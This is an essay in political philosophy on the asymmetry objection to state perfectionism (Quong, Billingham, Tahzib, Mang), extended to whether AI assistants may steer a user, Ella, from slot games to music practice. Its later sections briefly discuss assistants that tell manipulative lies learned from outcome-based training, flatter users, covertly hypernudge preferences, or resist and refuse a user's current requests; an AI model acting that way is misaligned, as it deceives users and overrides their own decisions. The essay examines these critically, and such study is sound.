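Many policies about justice also fail Gaus's standard. Citizens disagree about abortion, inheritance tax and prison sentences, and the losing side has no conclusive reason to accept the result. Most political liberals want the state to act on such questions anyway, so they still have to explain why disagreement should stop the state only when it concerns the good life. This is the asymmetry objection that Chan pressed against Nagel.

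Fowler and Stemplowska (2014), in *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*, explain why Quong rejects two easy replies. The first is that reasonable people do not disagree about justice. Quong thinks the dispute over abortion disproves this, and he even grants that people sometimes agree more about the good life than about justice, as they do about the harm of heavy drinking. The second reply is to accept Gaus's standard and whatever follows from it. Quong thinks no useful principle of justice would survive, because even if everyone agrees that people should have their fair share, they disagree about how much that is.

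Quong's own answer depends on how deep a disagreement goes. A disagreement is "justificatory" if the two sides reach different conclusions but share premises for judging each other's arguments. It is "foundational" if they share no such premises. In one of Quong's examples of a justificatory disagreement, Sara and Tony argue about whether the government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. Sara thinks equality of opportunity requires it. Tony thinks that equal hiring rules should not apply to private associations, and that forcing the Church would damage religious freedom too much. Each can see that the other is appealing to a value they both hold. If Tony's side wins a vote, Sara can regard the result as reasonable, though mistaken.

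Quong thinks reasonable citizens' disagreements about justice are always justificatory, while those about the good life may be foundational. Even people who agree on a conclusion about how to live may hold it for unrelated reasons. A Muslim may condemn drug-taking because the Quran forbids it, and a utilitarian because it causes suffering.

Dora, who opposed the opera grant but accepted the vote on it, suggests that a fair procedure could settle both sorts of dispute. Quong replies that, for a liberal, the reason for the policy must also appeal to values that the losing side can accept. He thinks the reason for a perfectionist policy is always ultimately a perfectionist one.

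### How much the two sides must share

Fowler and Stemplowska ask how much agreement a justificatory disagreement requires. They imagine Alice, who thinks privacy at work is an important political value, and Rob, who thinks it is not a value. Both believe in freedom and equality. If that shared belief is enough to make their disagreement justificatory, it is hard to see why Rob should accept a privacy law when he rejects the value behind it. If Alice and Rob must also agree that privacy at work matters, Rob would have a good reason to accept the law. But then many ordinary disputes about justice would be foundational, and Quong could exclude them only by calling one side unreasonable.

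Quong could say that reasonable citizens must recognise all the relevant values and give each a plausible weight. Fowler and Stemplowska answer that a dispute about weight can be as deep as any other. Most people on both sides of the abortion debate probably see some value in both the life of the foetus and a woman's control over her body. They disagree about how much each matters, and many of them hold their view as a fundamental conviction. A woman who loses a vote on abortion may feel she has less in common with the winners than with someone of a different religion.

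The appeal to plausible weights also helps Chan, who compared the life of a gifted musician with that of a drug addict. If no plausible weighting of values favours the addict's life, then no reasonable person prefers it, and the state may act on that judgment. Quong cannot object that people reach this conclusion for different ultimate reasons, because they also support justice for different ultimate reasons. A utilitarian supports fair cooperation because it increases welfare, and a believer may support it because God commands it.

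Fowler and Stemplowska also consider the idea that disputes about justice are only disputes about how to interpret shared principles. They compare these with disputes over the American constitution. Judges all accept the First Amendment, which protects free speech, but some read it as literally as possible and others read it in the light of the best moral principles. A strict literalist considers a moral argument about the text irrelevant, not just weak. If people can share a constitution and still reject each other's reasons in this way, a shared commitment to freedom and equality will not guarantee much common ground either.

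Part of Quong's distinction survives this. Sara has heard an argument from a freedom she values, whereas an arts council has no comparable argument for someone who thinks all art is worthless. Li (2017), in *Political Liberalism, Confucianism, and the Future of Democracy in East Asia*, also defends the distinction against the asymmetry objection. But few people who oppose arts grants think all art is worthless. Cy and Ben probably both value skill, drama and a good evening out, and disagree about how much of each an opera offers. Their disagreement looks very much like the one between Tony and Sara.

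### Defining the reasonable citizen

Quong has a reply that no fact about Cy and Ben could refute. As Billingham explains, the reasonable citizens in Quong's theory are imaginary members of an ideal liberal society, and Quong defines them by what they believe. They accept freedom, equality and fair cooperation, expect to disagree about religion and philosophy, think laws need justification by reasons they can all accept, and give political values priority over their other convictions. Quong calls this the "internal conception" of political liberalism. Its aim is to determine whether a liberal society could justify its laws to citizens who already hold liberal ideals, not to persuade anyone else.

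Quong's definition of a reasonable citizen includes no belief about what makes a life good. Even if every real person thinks friendship is valuable, a citizen could deny it and still be reasonable in Quong's sense, so neither surveys nor Mang's examples can help Mang. But this also means that the difference between disagreements about justice and disagreements about the good life follows from Quong's definition, as Lister pointed out, and is not something Quong discovered.

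Billingham argues that perfectionists can do the same thing. They can define reasonable citizens as people who accept freedom, equality and fairness, and who also accept that autonomy matters or that art and friendship are good for most people. Reasonable citizens who disagreed about arts funding would then share premises about the good, and the state could justify an opera grant to all of them. Quong admitted that he had "no very well developed objection" to this, but he asked why anyone would want it, since a perfectionist who thinks she knows what is good for people could say so without asking what imaginary citizens would accept.

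Billingham answers that a perfectionist may believe that people reasonably disagree about most questions of value but not all. The perfectionist would then have good reason to show that her policies rest only on judgments that are not open to reasonable disagreement. She could also show that her theory is no worse than Quong's by his own standard.

Billingham doubts that Quong could defend his definition by saying that it relies on less controversial ideas. Many utilitarians and perfectionists believe in freedom and equality but reject the demand for public justification, which Quong builds into his definition. Quong also lets the state appeal to public safety, which is hardly a fundamental liberal ideal, because everyone can be expected to accept it and because it protects free and equal citizens. Billingham thinks a perfectionist can say much the same about art, which contributes to citizens'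 well-being and gives them worthwhile options to choose from.

Quong had also given up this line of defence in an earlier dispute. Gaus had called his theory sectarian because it imposes laws on everyone but justifies them only to people who already accept a demanding set of liberal beliefs. Billingham reports that Kevin Vallier, another political theorist, later renewed the charge, arguing that Quong's version of political liberalism excludes too many people if a workable version can include more. Those excluded include citizens who care about political values but weigh them against their religious convictions. Quong replied that such citizens might veto a law against discrimination in employment, and that a liberal theory has to guarantee liberal results. He thinks it matters that a theory includes the right people, and that including more people has no value in itself. But someone who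 holds this view can't reject the perfectionist's definition merely because it leaves more people out.

So Quong has to show that his definition is the right one. He has more recently argued that citizens treat one another justly only if they settle political questions on a shared basis. Billingham objects that this doesn't tell us what the shared basis should contain. A perfectionist who thinks that citizens owe one another the conditions of autonomy will include that duty in the shared basis.

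Billingham's argument is effective against Quong, but it gives perfectionists little support. If Cy denies that art has any value and the council replies that reasonable citizens accept it by definition, the council has given him no reason to change his mind. People with far more controversial aims could use the same method. A Catholic government could define reasonable citizens as those who accept the Church's teaching on marriage, and then claim to have justified its divorce law to all of them. Billingham concludes that there may be no principled way to choose between such definitions, and he agrees with Gaus and Vallier that a theory of respect for real people should avoid sectarianism. Their alternative, which starts from idealised versions of actual citizens, would not help the opera grant much, because anyone with sufficient reason to reject a coercive law can defeat that law.

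### Tahzib's perfectionist axioms

Tahzib has nevertheless built a theory of this kind. In *A Perfectionist Theory of Justice* (2022), he criticises moderate perfectionists for not explaining what they mean when they say that reasonable people cannot reject certain judgments about the good. Somebody could sensibly dispute any such judgment, and finding out whether all reasonable people actually accept them would be a huge task. According to Mang, Tahzib's solution is to treat moral, intellectual and artistic excellence as axioms, as Rawls treats freedom, equality and fairness. Anyone who denies that artistic excellence has intrinsic value then counts as unreasonable, and the state may disregard their objection to an art gallery.

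In his 2019 thesis, Tahzib also answers Quong's question about why a perfectionist would want public justification. He thinks Chan, Mang and others invited the question because they borrowed the idea from their opponents to use it against them. A perfectionist needs a reason of her own, and Tahzib finds one in civic friendship, which he describes as a relationship between citizens who cooperate, care about one another for more than selfish reasons, and act together on shared values. Most perfectionists count friendship among the things that make a life good. If civic friends do not impose laws that the others could reasonably reject, a perfectionist should value public justification as part of a good life.

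Tahzib's case depends on the claim that friends need to share substantial values. He imagines Adam, a factory farmer, and Betty, an animal rights activist, who also disagree about everything else. They can be kind to each other, but there is little they can do together wholeheartedly. Billingham had objected that citizens could be civic friends without public justification. They could argue honestly, support only laws for which they had good grounds, and respect one another's dignity, even if others rejected some of their reasons. Tahzib replies that such citizens would treat one another well but would not act together on shared values.

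This explains why a perfectionist might care about agreement, but it fits badly with the axioms. People are friends with actual people, and they share a value only if both hold it. If Cy sees nothing in artistic excellence, the council does not share that value with him just by declaring that every reasonable citizen holds it, and he might find it friendlier if the council admitted that it had outvoted him.

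### Mang's later position

Mang objects that Tahzib's argument risks being circular. If reasonable citizens accept perfectionist values by definition, the argument can persuade only people who are already perfectionists. Tahzib gives some reasons to think the three kinds of excellence are essential to a flourishing life, and Mang thinks perfectionists should rely on reasons like these and drop the definition.

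In 2013 Mang thought that every rational citizen should accept his qualified judgments. He now says that perfectionists need not claim that any judgment about the good is beyond reasonable rejection. He thinks the state may act on a judgment if it is sound, if people widely accept it without much controversy, and if its force does not depend on a complete moral doctrine.

Mang needs all of these conditions. Without the soundness requirement, officials could appeal to a popular racial prejudice, and he thinks they would then fail to respect citizens as rational people. Without the requirement of wide acceptance, a government could impose any doctrine it believed to be true. Of these conditions, Wall disputes the one about complete doctrines. A perfectionist who has such a doctrine and values civility might offer citizens only its uncontroversial parts. Mang doubts that a government could rely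 on the whole doctrine while telling citizens only about those parts, and he notes that Rawls would object to the concealment.

Wall's side can also ask why civility is valuable, since a full answer would seem to require a complete doctrine. Mang replies that citizens can have good enough reasons to value civility without tracing those reasons to the foundations of ethics. This seems right, because people who keep their promises can usually explain why promises matter, even though very few have a theory of metaphysics.

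Mang's new position is more plausible than his old one, but it no longer offers a justification to every reasonable citizen. It allows the state to act on a judgment because it is sound and most people accept it, even if a few reject it for good reasons. Quong would say that this abandons public justification. Mang could reply that Quong manages to justify laws to everyone only by deciding in advance whom "everyone" includes.

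The opera grant does fairly well by Mang's new test because most people believe music enriches human life and can check this against their own experience. The soprano's medal does worse if the council awards it on the grounds that great singing ought to exist even if nobody benefits. Many music lovers have never considered that idea, and some would reject it. The football fan may therefore have a stronger objection to the council's reason for the medal, which costs him almost nothing, than to its reason for the grant, which he helps pay for.

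## Whether the objection applies to AI assistants

Companies that build AI assistants face a version of the arts council's question. They must decide how an assistant should answer someone who asks what to do with a free evening, and whether it should ever suggest something better than what the person asked for. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than a billion people using standalone AI systems each month, so these decisions affect far more people than an opera grant does.

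### Proposals for assistants that help people live well

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, criticize this work for concentrating on preventing harm. They compare it to twentieth-century psychology, which studied mental illness much more than living well. They want developers to build safe systems that also support flourishing. These systems would resemble doctors and lawyers, whose clients want better judgment than their own but keep the final decision.

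The paper tries to avoid paternalism by distinguishing "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". Under consented guidance, a user authorises a system to bring her immediate actions into line with her own higher goals. Under technocratic imposition, somebody else sets those goals. The distinction deals with the clear cases, but the paper leaves the hardest questions open, including when a system may, for the sake of a user's long-term flourishing, "constrain, redirect or resist" what she says she wants. It also leaves open who has the standing to define flourishing, and mentions individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates.

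*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the way developers often train systems on people's preferences. A record of preferences doesn't show whether someone scrolls for hours because she enjoys it or because she can't stop. The paper proposes "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about and why, which should help a system tell enduring values from addictions and passing fads.

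Edelman and colleagues say that their approach imposes no single vision of flourishing. This is true in that people would still choose their own values, but their thick models would also limit what can count as a value. A devoted player of slot games might find his favourite pastime classed as an addiction. They point out that economists who try to filter out distorted preferences have to borrow judgments about flourishing from elsewhere. Thick models seem to need such judgments too, although Edelman and colleagues hope to base them on which changes of mind people would endorse on reflection.

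Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, trust preferences even less. They want every system to competently solve the user's actual problem while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Above that fixed minimum, they accept many legitimate ways of trading one value against another, and they let the user's own goal determine what counts as good advice. This seems to imply that an assistant should never tell a gambler that a worthless betting system works, but also should not rank pianists above gamblers.

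Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that an AI system cannot be completely neutral about politics. Their reasons are that a moderate position is still a position, that silence favours the stronger side, and that training data carries the biases of the people who produced it. But they follow Raz in holding that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways to approximate it. In a single reply, for example, a system can refuse to answer, avoid the question, present every reasonable view or label its own bias. Across the market, systems with different biases can provide some balance.

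Much of this argument is about effects and hidden motives, so it counts against neutrality of effect more than neutrality of justification. A company cannot ensure that its assistant leaves every pastime as popular as before, but it can decline to act on the view that one pastime is nobler than another. Fisher and colleagues also assert, with little argument, that principles philosophers wrote for the state apply to private developers. This is the step a critic of AI assistants most needs to defend.

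### Ella's free hour

Suppose Ella has an hour free after work. She owns a keyboard, and she also plays a slot game on her phone for small sums. Her AI assistant suggests that she practise music.

The details could vary. Ella might have asked which of the two to do, or asked only for a new slot game. The suggestion might rest on doubt about her judgment, or just on the fact that she has a concert in June. It might be a single reply or come from a rule the company applies to all its users. Quong aimed his charges at governments, so what they imply about Ella is an inference from his definitions, not something he argued.

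### Doubting the user

The charge of paternalism is the easiest part of the objection to extend to AI assistants. Quong defines paternalism in terms of doubt about someone's judgment, and his definition already covers private people, such as the woman who offers her boyfriend dinner if he finishes his paper.

It is hard to say who doubts Ella. It is unclear whether a language model has motives, and probably nobody at the company has thought about her. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, argues that AI models exercise some power of their own because their designers cannot foresee or control every decision, but he doesn't infer that the models are morally responsible. A practical solution is to ask what justifications are available for the suggestion, as Quong does with governments.

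If Ella asked which activity would be the better use of her hour, the assistant could recommend practice because she has told it that the concert matters to her. This justification relies on her aims and implies no doubt about her. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari 2023) similarly holds that an AI system assists people when it helps them advance the plans that matter to them. Even if Ella asked only for a slot game, the assistant could rely on her aims without implying doubt about her by mentioning that the rehearsal has moved to tomorrow. This gives her a fact she lacked, and she can still decide to play.

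An assistant can also act on doubts about a user's self-control when the user has asked for advice. For example, it might recommend practice because its records show that Ella never stops after an hour of slots. Taken literally, Quong's definition makes this paternalistic. But she asked for an outside opinion, so it is hard to see how the answer denies that she can run her own life. The case is even clearer if she told the assistant in January to keep her away from slots on weekdays, because it is then acting on her own low opinion of her self-control.

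Consent can go out of date, though. Suppose that in June Ella says she wants to play anyway. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals, and her January instruction states such a goal. But the June request is also hers, and an assistant that refuses it puts her earlier judgment above her later one. Reminding her of what she said in January seems fine. Refusing would be justified only if she had asked in January for her later requests to be ignored, and even then she should be able to cancel the arrangement with some notice.

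The charge is strongest when Ella asked only for a game and the assistant recommends practice on the grounds that people like her waste their evenings. This resembles the letter in which a councillor told a former chorus singer how moving opera is. If the company has the assistant make the same suggestion to everyone who mentions slots, the suggestion implies little about Ella, as Turner argued about general policies. But an assistant can also use personal records. Telling Ella "You have spent eleven hours on slots this month" is like the personal note in Turner's example of the park tickets, which was the more offensive of the two.

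Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, defends AI "choice engines" that help people overcome missing information and biases, including biases that lead them to harm their future selves. He argues that these systems can preserve autonomy and respect dignity. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that even his liberal version of them steers people towards choices they would not have made on their own.

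On Quong's definition, Ella's freedom to opt out does not settle whether the assistant is treating her paternalistically. Sunstein has a better defence if the assistant only helps her avoid losses she would later regret. That defence doesn't cover steering her away from a game she enjoys and can afford on the grounds that music is a finer thing to care about.

### How people receive advice they did not request

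Experiments suggest that people take unrequested help as a sign of doubt in them. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions, the worker asked a colleague or ChatGPT for help. In others, the helper offered without being asked. Participants rated how much the helper threatened their view of themselves, for example by making them question their competence. The table gives the average scores, and higher numbers mean more threat.

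| Helper | Help they requested | Help they did not request |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help from both colleagues and ChatGPT, but the difference was only a third as large for ChatGPT, partly because people already found it more threatening to ask ChatGPT for help than to ask a colleague. In a second experiment, with 571 workers, an AI tool that offered help and asked "Would you like me to proceed?" scored 2.93 on threat. One that drafted the presentation without asking scored 2.84, which was not significantly different. Requested help scored 2.47, so asking permission did not remove the added threat of unrequested help.

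These participants imagined a task at work, where competence matters a great deal. A suggestion about how to spend a free hour might bother them less. Feeling threatened is also not the same as being wronged. The results are more relevant to Turner's worry about how people regard one another than to Quong's claim about moral status, since people may feel that an assistant looks down on them whatever the reason for its advice.

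*Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) reports mixed reactions to a writing assistant. Some users welcomed its unrequested ideas. One participant appreciated its suggestions about phrasing but felt that "my territory was invaded" when it proposed themes. That fits the view that correcting someone's ends is more intrusive than correcting her means, though it is only one person's reaction. The study also suggests that users may have kept their sense of control because they could easily reject suggestions. Ella can dismiss a sentence about music practice just as easily, so if the assistant is paternalistic, the wrong is probably small.

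### Manipulation without a tax

The charge of manipulation needs further argument. Quong's test counts opera subsidies as manipulative because taxes fund them, but an assistant's suggestion takes nothing from Ella. She still has the keyboard and the slot game she had before. By this test, the suggestion doesn't manipulate her, whether or not she asked for it and whatever the company thinks of her judgment.

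Suppose Ella pays a monthly fee for an assistant that finds whatever she asks for. The company then changes it to list slot games below forty piano exercises, hoping she will give up looking for the games and practise. A critic could compare her situation with the service she is entitled to expect. By that comparison, if the change works and she preferred the old version, the case meets both parts of Quong's test.

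As with Kramer's reply about taxes, the result depends on what people already owe one another. If the company had advertised an assistant that discourages gambling, Ella would be getting what she paid for. What the company owes users of a free assistant is less clear, but they can at least expect the assistant not to say it found no games when it found several.

In Raz's sense, someone can manipulate Ella without changing her options, by perverting the way she reaches decisions. Kazeev and Phan explain that an assistant might come to do this if developers train it purely to produce good outcomes, because it will learn that some lies are useful. An exaggerated compliment, for example, may keep a runner training for a marathon. They call this "the paternalism loophole" and close it by treating honesty as a limit that no benefit can outweigh. An assistant that tells Ella she is unusually gifted,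 just to get her to practise, manipulates her even if she asked for advice and ends up happier.

An openly stated opinion is different because it does not trick the user. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that an assistant should make value conflicts visible instead of mirroring the user's opinion, and should be able to maintain a different view under pressure. An assistant that follows this advice could tell Ella that it thinks practice is more worthwhile, explain why, and then find her the game, though she might find this presumptuous.

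Ella can assess a single reply, but she will find it much harder to notice that for a year the assistant has brought up music every time she sounded bored. Lazar uses the legal scholar Karen Yeung's term "hypernudging" for systems that continually adjust which options they make easy based on what each user does. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) gives some evidence that repeated conversations can change what people want. In this randomised trial, participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after, they reported whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. Emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it.

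Piano lessons change people's preferences without manipulating them, so a changed preference does not prove manipulation. The charge of manipulation becomes serious if the company sets out to change what its users want and hides this from them. The company could largely avoid the charge by publishing the rule and letting users switch it off.

### Whether a company holds political power

If only coercion needs a public justification, the company doesn't owe Ella one. Quong thinks every exercise of political power needs one, so on his view the company owes her a justification only if it has something like political power.

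Lazar makes the best case that the objection applies to AI assistants. He imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual society whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. Its designers need no threats, and nobody has a duty to obey them because nobody can disobey. We would still ask what gave them the right to decide which acts to allow. He concludes that questions of authority arise wherever someone governs, which he defines as settling and implementing the norms of an institution or community. In his view, companies already govern their users when they train models to refuse certain requests.

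The number of users strengthens this case. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* quotes Lazar's claim that "never before have so many people been subject to so much private authority". *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that when private rule-making "looks and feels public in its effects", people judge it by public standards. Neuman's *Justice After Identity* (2026) also treats alignment as a question of justified governance. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) objects that Anthropic's rules for its assistant, Claude, place the company above the businesses and individuals who use Claude. Publishing such rules makes them transparent but does not give the company the right to make them.

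On the other hand, Ella has no duty to follow the assistant's advice, and she can stop using the assistant. *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes Rawls's view that citizens must use shared reasons to justify their "coercive political power over one another". A company that recommends music practice has no such power over Ella. Fisher and colleagues also mention that private companies have free speech rights.

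A company's influence looks political only when people cannot easily escape it, so the number of users alone doesn't settle whether the objection applies to AI assistants. If a company with a billion users persuaded one in two hundred of them to swap an hour of slot machines for an hour of music each week, it would change the habits of five million people. A popular television series about pianists might change as many people's habits, and its producers would not owe slot players a neutral reason for making it.

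Lazar thinks the benefits of algorithmic systems are too great for people to give them up. That is probably true of AI assistants in general, but Ella only needs to be able to leave this one. If she can choose among several assistants with different outlooks, the company's rule is like a magazine's editorial line. Her freedom to leave is worth much less if every company adopts the same rule, if her employer chooses the assistant, or if she would lose years of stored notes by switching.

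*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) argues that some AI systems may be advocates, but that the public needs several pluralistic ones that people widely use and trust. Laukkonen and colleagues want many communities to be able to adapt AI systems to their own values, so that no single institution controls everyone's defaults. Either arrangement would make it easier for Ella to leave.

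Even if the company does govern its users, Lazar's argument applies only to a rule that covers every user, because a single reply to Ella is not a norm. The argument is strongest when the rule removes an option, as when an assistant refuses to discuss gambling at all. A rule that only adds a suggestion leaves the slot game available. If users can switch the suggestion off, those who keep it have also given the company some authority to make it.

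A company that owed its users neutral reasons might struggle to find them. Lazar points out that a law can permit slot games without approving of them by not mentioning them, whereas a designer has to build every option and decide which to make prominent. He concludes that these systems have no relatively neutral middle ground between prohibiting something and endorsing it. That seems too strong for a general assistant. An assistant that finds whatever people ask for is much like a library, which can lend a book on poker without endorsing poker.

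Rankings are harder to make neutral, since something has to come first. But the company could rank activities by how well they fit each user's stated goals. The assistant would then recommend practice to Ella and a casino guide to someone who loves casinos. This rule has a neutral justification, so it is no longer perfectionist, and a company that wants to favour music because music is better cannot use it.

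The question is much simpler when a government sets the rule. Laukkonen and colleagues note that Chinese law requires generative AI systems to align with core socialist values. If a state similarly required all assistants to recommend music over slots because music is more worthwhile, Quong's objection would apply to that state as it does to an arts council.

### Whose opinion Ella hears

Nussbaum's charge of insult depended on the government's control over citizens' rights and opportunities, and an ordinary AI company does not run Ella's courts or schools. If she takes the suggestion as the company's opinion, it is closer to a neighbour's remark than to an official ranking of her way of life. She would expect to hear it from a piano school's app. But if her city provides the assistant on its website, the same words express the city's view, and she has the same complaint that Cy had about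 the resolution praising opera.

A private reply also does little to lower Ella's standing with others, especially if she asked for it. A published rule that the assistant should discourage slot games is more like a public statement. Slot players may resent it, as they might resent a newspaper columnist who called their hobby a waste of time, but the company has not made them second-class citizens.

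This makes democratic control, a popular remedy for private power, less attractive. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* argues that democratic institutions should determine the principles that govern AI. Laukkonen and colleagues describe an experiment that Anthropic has already run with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in which a thousand members of the public drafted principles for training a model. Democratic authorisation would answer the complaint that nobody chose the company to make the rules. But if a public assembly voted that assistants should rank music above slots, Ella could no longer dismiss the suggestion as a company's taste, because it would be her fellow citizens' official judgment on how she spends her evenings. The assembly could avoid this by deciding when assistants may refuse a request and how honest they must be, and leaving each user to rank her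 own pastimes.
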